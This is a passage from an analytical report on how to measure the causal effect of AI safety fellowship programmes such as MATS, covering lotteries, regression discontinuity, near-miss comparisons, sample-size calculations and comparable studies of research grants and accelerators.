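Programmes can also help employers by identifying good people. MATS's interviewees said that having worked with someone, or hearing about them from a trusted colleague, was better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship gives a mentor several months to observe someone. Thomas-Walters accepted that this could save employers a lot of effort even if a programme caused no additional placements.

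Reading CVs is the smaller part of that effort. People interviewed or cited in *New talent is coming to AI safety* put the time per application at 30 seconds to five minutes, so the 670 that one employer received would take 6 to 56 hours. A fellowship also has to read its own applicants' CVs, but several employers can then use the result. Avoiding a bad hire is probably worth more, especially when a senior person would otherwise spend months supervising someone unsuitable.

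Some employers told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to show whether a researcher can do well without close supervision. Some would prefer four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but produce less research. Employers also wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, because almost everyone gets good references. These changes would improve selection but not necessarily training.

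The replaceability argument is weakest for founders. If an alumnus starts an organisation with 20 research posts, those posts might not have existed otherwise, and the illustrative programme's figure of 10 added researchers would seem far too low. But if 15 of the 20 researchers would have worked on alignment elsewhere, and nobody else filled those jobs, the organisation adds only five people to the field. It may also take money and senior staff from other organisations. Żurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, though she thought it could probably use more.

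Kidd thinks founders and field-builders get too little status and support, and that starting organisations is one of the main ways to make use of the growing number of applicants. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs a programme that produces founders, and says that many of his arguments need more evidence. His argument does fit what employers say about the shortage of supervision. A new organisation adds most when its founder can lead research and train others, because it then provides supervision as well as junior posts.

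### Evaluations that funders have not published

Kidd also says Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has done several very detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact, and he expects it has done the same for its other large grantees. He thinks this work might be better than an outside evaluation, because judging alignment research requires technical knowledge that few professional evaluators have. He would still prefer an independent analysis by a capable team, but thinks such a team would be hard to recruit.

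Critics replied that specialists in AI safety are not necessarily good at measuring impact, and that a funder chooses between grants rather than measuring what each programme causes. Publication would let others check the assumptions and help programmes learn from each other. A funder can reasonably judge MATS the best grant available without estimating how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, so even a very detailed investigation may not include that number.

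## What study would measure a programme's effect?

A programme can estimate how many of its fellows would have entered the field anyway by finding out what happened to similar applicants it turned away. The fairest method is to choose by lottery among applicants who are good enough to admit. The next best is regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below an admission line. Simply comparing fellows with near-miss applicants is the weakest design, but it requires very few resources. The audit of 17 programmes found no published example of any of these designs. Most programmes are too small to get a clear answer from one cohort.

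### A lottery among qualified applicants

In a lottery, the programme identifies the applicants who are good enough, then offers places to some of them at random. Later, perhaps after 18 months, it checks what share of those with and without offers work in the field. Because the offers were random, the two groups should have been about equally able and committed at the start, so the difference between the shares estimates the average effect of an offer on everyone in the draw.

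Comparing applicants who won a random draw for places with those who lost requires few assumptions. The programme has to find nearly everyone in both groups later, and it has to count winners who turned down the offer as winners. If losing the draw discourages people, the difference between the groups will include that harm as well as the programme's effect.

The main drawback is that a weaker applicant sometimes gets a place ahead of a stronger one, but a programme can limit this by drawing lots for only some places. In summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. It could have let mentors fill 60 places with their top choices, then drawn lots for the other 60 among the remaining 123 people. An even milder version would randomise only the order of the waiting list, although few places may open up for people on it.

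### Regression discontinuity

Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who scores 70 or more. Well away from that cutoff, the share of applicants who later work in the field rises by one percentage point with each extra mark. If 50% of those who scored 69 later work in the field, compared with 66% of those who scored 70, one point of the 16-point gap is the usual rise and the other 15 are the programme's effect.

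The design works only if nothing else changes suddenly at the line and nobody pushes particular applicants over it. A reviewer who raises a favourite from 69 to 70 would spoil the comparison. To detect such problems, researchers check whether unusually many scores fall just above the line, and whether applicants just above and just below it had similar backgrounds when they applied.

Regression discontinuity works even when a programme admits everyone who meets a fixed standard, as long as reviewers don't adjust scores to get the decision they want. An organiser who works with ML4Good objected that such a cutoff isn't arbitrary, but the method doesn't require an arbitrary cutoff.

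Because the scores already exist, a programme could run this study on past cohorts with some staff time. MATS would find it harder than most, because mentors rank their own applicants and there is no single cutoff for admission. About 600 people passed a cutoff to reach the last stage, but most of them got no offer. If passing that cutoff raised someone's chance of an offer by ten percentage points, a fellowship that made people 15 points more likely to stay in the field would produce a gap of only 1.5 points between applicants just above the cutoff and those just below it.

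MATS could instead combine all the mentors' ranked lists, aligned at each mentor's cutoff for offers, and compare the one or two applicants just above the cutoff with the one or two just below it. A study of Dutch research grants did much the same with the rankings of many committees.

### A plain comparison with near-miss applicants

The simplest study compares everyone admitted with everyone on the waiting list. This measures the programme's effect only if the two groups would have done equally well without it. They probably would not have, because mentors preferred the people they admitted, so the comparison will usually overstate the effect. A small gap is therefore more informative than a large one. If fellows do hardly any better than the waiting list, the programme probably has little effect on the outcome measured, provided that the groups are large enough.

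*Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* shows that such a study can be small and use public records to measure outcomes. It compares the publications and federal grants of 55 fellows of an American cancer-research training programme with those of 47 unsuccessful applicants. The researchers removed identifying details from the abstracts before classifying them, which made it harder to favour the fellows. The two groups were similar on several demographic characteristics, but that doesn't show they were equally promising.

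Adjusting for earlier publications helps, but it may not be enough. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian grant winners in medicine did not increase their articles or citations more than rejected applicants did. Combining this result with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small apparent benefit, which the paper attributes to young scientists who already published a lot and whose output was growing anyway. A fellowship that admits people with good publication records could look effective for the same reason.

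A programme also needs to follow everyone it turned away, including those who never applied again. Earlier research on grants found that rejected applicants who reapplied later had more citations per paper than the winners, which suggested that failure had made them stronger. A later analysis of six funders in Europe and North America concluded that the rejected applicants who reapplied were probably already better than those who didn't. Someone who looked only at MATS's returning applicants could make the same mistake of crediting rejection for a difference that already existed.

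Looking up all 183 people who got an offer or a place on the waiting list in summer 2026 would take only about 60 hours if each search took 20 minutes.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose half of the people a programme turns away are still in the field after 18 months, and the programme hopes to show that admission raises this to 65%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. With these standards, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the shares in the two groups, the number of people needed is roughly:

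people per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 = 167

A slightly more exact formula gives 170. The number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

| Share still in the field, turned away → admitted | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% → 70% | About 93 |
| 50% → 65% | About 170 |
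| 50% → 60% | About 390 |
| 50% → 57% | About 800 |
| 50% → 55% | About 1,560 |

A study of one MATS cohort, with 120 people admitted and 63 on the waiting list, could reliably detect only a gap of about 22 points or more between the two groups. In the previous section's illustrative programme, 80 of 100 alumni entered the field, and 20 of those 80 needed the programme to do so. The true gap would then be 20 points (80% against 60%), and one cohort would be almost large enough to detect it. If only a tenth of the entrants had needed the programme, the gap would be eight points and the study would probably miss it.

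The partial lottery described above would put 60 people in one group and 63 in the other, so one round could detect a gap of about 25 points. Three similar rounds could detect a gap of about 15 points, and MATS runs three a year. LASR Labs has 12 to 16 people in a cohort, so it would need about 12 cohorts to reach 170 participants.

Regression discontinuity needs even more people than a lottery. Everyone above the admission cutoff has a higher score than everyone below it, so the analysis has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of being a stronger applicant. If scores are spread evenly around the cutoff and outcomes rise linearly with score, this takes four times as many people as a lottery, or about 680 on each side of the cutoff to detect a rise from 50% to 65%. Their scores also have to be fairly close to the cutoff, because the relationship may not be linear over a wider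 range.

No single fellowship has that many near-miss applicants in a year. If each programme could supply 60 people on each side of its admissions cutoff, the study would need 11 or 12 programmes. They would all have to measure the same outcome after the same interval, and compare each applicant with the cutoff at the programme they applied to. The result would be an average across programmes, so a very good one could hide several useless ones. Still, a funder that supports many programmes could use that average.

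A study that finds no clear effect may have been too small to detect one. If a programme raised the share of people working in the field from 50% to 60%, a study with 50 people in each group would probably get a result that chance could explain. Reporting the range of effects that fit the data would help readers avoid wrongly concluding that the programme didn't work.

### What similar studies found elsewhere

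*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines applicants with recent doctorates who sought a Dutch early-career grant of €250,000. Committees scored the proposals and funded everyone above a strict cutoff, so Bol and colleagues could compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it.

| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
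| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won the grant also received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who narrowly missed it. But their publications, citations and h-index did not jump at the funding cutoff. The grant seems to have helped people's careers without making them measurably more productive. If alignment fellowships work the same way, they could raise the share of alumni with jobs in the field while adding little research.

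Part of the gap arose because losers applied less often for the next grant. The gap is therefore a poor guide to what would happen without the grant, since nobody would be discouraged by losing it. Studies of fellowships could have the same problem, because some people gave up on AI safety after a rejection.

The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. In the later analysis of six funders, 20% of applicants who narrowly won an early-career grant won a later one, compared with 18% of those who narrowly lost. Most of those funders had no strict cutoff, so the researchers had to estimate one, and they could see only later applications to the same funder.

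American postdoctoral fellowships are closer to what MATS offers, since they pay someone to do research for a limited time. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, studied awards from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. According to NBER's research summary, *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018), the study followed 14,276 applicants and compared fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had very similar characteristics. A fellowship raised the chance of winning any later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01, a grant that usually marks an independent career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

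If an alignment fellowship had an effect of about seven points, a lottery would need about 800 people in each group to detect it. MATS would need more than four years to reach that number at 60 lottery places a round. The effect could be larger, because many applicants to alignment fellowships are earlier in their careers than postdoctoral researchers and have fewer other ways to get training.

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) examines which parts of a programme matter. Start-Up Chile, a government programme, gave new companies about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. Two months in, participants could compete for a place in a smaller "school", which provided monthly meetings with staff and industry experts, introductions to useful people, and publicity.

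On the more cautious estimates, the school seems to have roughly tripled the money companies raised, from an average of $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled their staff from 0.9 to 1.8. The cash and office space had no detectable effect on their own. This fits with what MATS alumni say about the value of their peers and mentors, and it suggests that a stipend and office space might not achieve much without them.

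The null result for cash and office space is less convincing than it looks. Among the 3,258 applicants, ranking above the line raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points, because some companies declined and staff made exceptions. In a comparison of companies on either side of the line, any effect on participants would therefore appear at about a sixth of its real size. For the school, ranking above the line raised the chance of a place by about 52 points, but only 276 companies competed and 59 got in. Companies above the school's line were also more likely to have raised money before they joined the programme, mostly from sources such as family and friends. Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board throughout the research.

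Only 9% of applicants answered Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee's survey, while 72% of participants answered a later one, so they relied heavily on LinkedIn, Facebook and a business database. An alignment programme that surveyed its rejected applicants could expect a similar gap in response rates.

### Attempts in the same community

In 2012 CFAR, which ran the early training programmes with MIRI, allocated some places at its summer workshops on reasoning by lottery. It admitted 15 people, kept 17 as a comparison group, and surveyed both groups before the workshops and about a year later. Income, happiness and exercise showed no visible improvement. CFAR's *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys) reports that the trial did find gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems, but CFAR had asked a large number of questions and expected some positive results to be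 flukes.

With groups this small, the trial could reliably detect only very large effects, of about one standard deviation, which is enough to move an average person above 84% of the others.

CFAR then switched to a larger study with no comparison group. Of 196 people who completed a survey before a workshop in 2014 or 2015, 135 answered another about a year later. Their happiness had risen by 0.19 standard deviations. A lottery would need about 435 people in each group to detect a change of that size, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But without a comparison group, CFAR couldn't tell how much happier these people would have become anyway.

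Keys explains that another lottery would have been expensive, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. Oversubscribed fellowships don't have this problem. MATS, for example, already turns away people its mentors would accept.

In the closest recent attempt, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees of EAGxAustralia 2023, an effective altruism conference they helped organise, before the event and about six months after it. They also surveyed people from the local mailing list and other groups who had not attended, at the same two points, and compared the changes in the two groups. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels but assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

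There was no convincing effect on any of the 20 measures, which included how many events people attended and how often they applied for jobs at EA organisations. The only statistically significant difference was in donations, and it came largely from a few big donors in the comparison group who probably give once a year. The two groups also differed a lot to begin with. Attendees averaged 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 in the comparison group, and applied for jobs and grants much more often.

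Only 78 people completed both surveys. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought they could rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures, but a commenter calculated that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points on the answer scales. An 80% chance would have required about 200 people in each group. The organisation behind these conferences replied that much of their value probably comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator, which a survey of average habits would miss. That could be true, since some respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey named conferences among their top influences.

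The study cost about A$4,000 and took about 100 hours of work. A fellowship could easily provide both, and its waiting list would be a much better comparison group than a mailing list.

### Objections from the programmes

Ryan Kidd of MATS objects that mentors wouldn't accept fellows chosen at random. Mentors volunteer their time and want the best people available, and MATS can't make them take anyone. He also thinks that even slightly worse fellows would be a serious loss if very advanced AI is only a few years away. These are strong arguments against a lottery among all applicants, but much weaker ones against a draw among people a mentor has already ranked, especially if mentors can fill half of their places before the draw. They don't apply to a study of past cohorts, which wouldn't change who gets in.

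Kidd's second worry is that results would come too late. A new lottery would take about two years to produce its first useful results, but a programme could look up its 2024 applicants now, since they applied about two years ago.

The choice of outcome matters because MATS says its main aim is to speed people up. Suppose that fellows start work in the field after six months and near-miss applicants after 12. A study that checked only whether people worked in the field at 18 months would find no effect, even though each fellow had started six months earlier. Counting the months each person had worked in the field by then would show the difference.

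The ML4Good organiser raised a harder problem, which is that comparing the last person admitted with the first person rejected reveals very little about a bootcamp's value if it exists mainly for its best three participants. A programme may make the most difference to applicants near the admission cutoff if the strongest applicants need it least, but a study of only those near the cutoff can't test that. Such a study can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it can't show whether the first 20 are worth having. A lottery that included the strongest applicants could show that, but mentors would like that version least.

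Even then, if one fellow in 60 is exceptional, one group of 170 could easily have five such people and the other only one, just by chance.

Rejected applicants can also join another programme, or get into the same one later. Suppose a fellowship makes people 15 points more likely to stay in the field than no fellowship would, and 30% of those turned away join another that is just as good. The gap between accepted and rejected applicants would shrink to 10.5 points, and a study would need about twice as many people to detect it. The smaller figure is the right one for deciding whether to fund that fellowship, given that the others exist, but too low for deciding whether to fund fellowships in general.

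None of the three designs shows whether a programme adds researchers to the field or only changes who gets the jobs. Imagine that 100 people are admitted and 100 turned away, and that employers have 120 jobs for them. Without the programme, 60 people from each group would be hired. If employers favour fellows, they might hire 70 fellows and 50 of the others. Even a perfect lottery would measure an effect of 20 percentage points, but the number of researchers would still be 120. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to ask employers whom they would have hired if the fellow hadn't applied.

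People applied to get a place, and many would not expect a programme to use their applications to study their careers. The audit suggests that programmes either ask past applicants for permission or document a legitimate reason for using the data, and that they replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals. One drawback of asking permission is that people who have left the field may be less likely to reply. For future rounds, a tick-box on the application form would be enough to get consent.

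A programme that analyses its own records could also publish only good results. To prevent this, it could publish its outcome measures and method before anyone looks at the data, and have someone who doesn't know which applicants got in decide who counts as working in the field. Kairos is already building a database of programme participants and job applicants who agree to share their information, which could provide much of the data a joint study would need.
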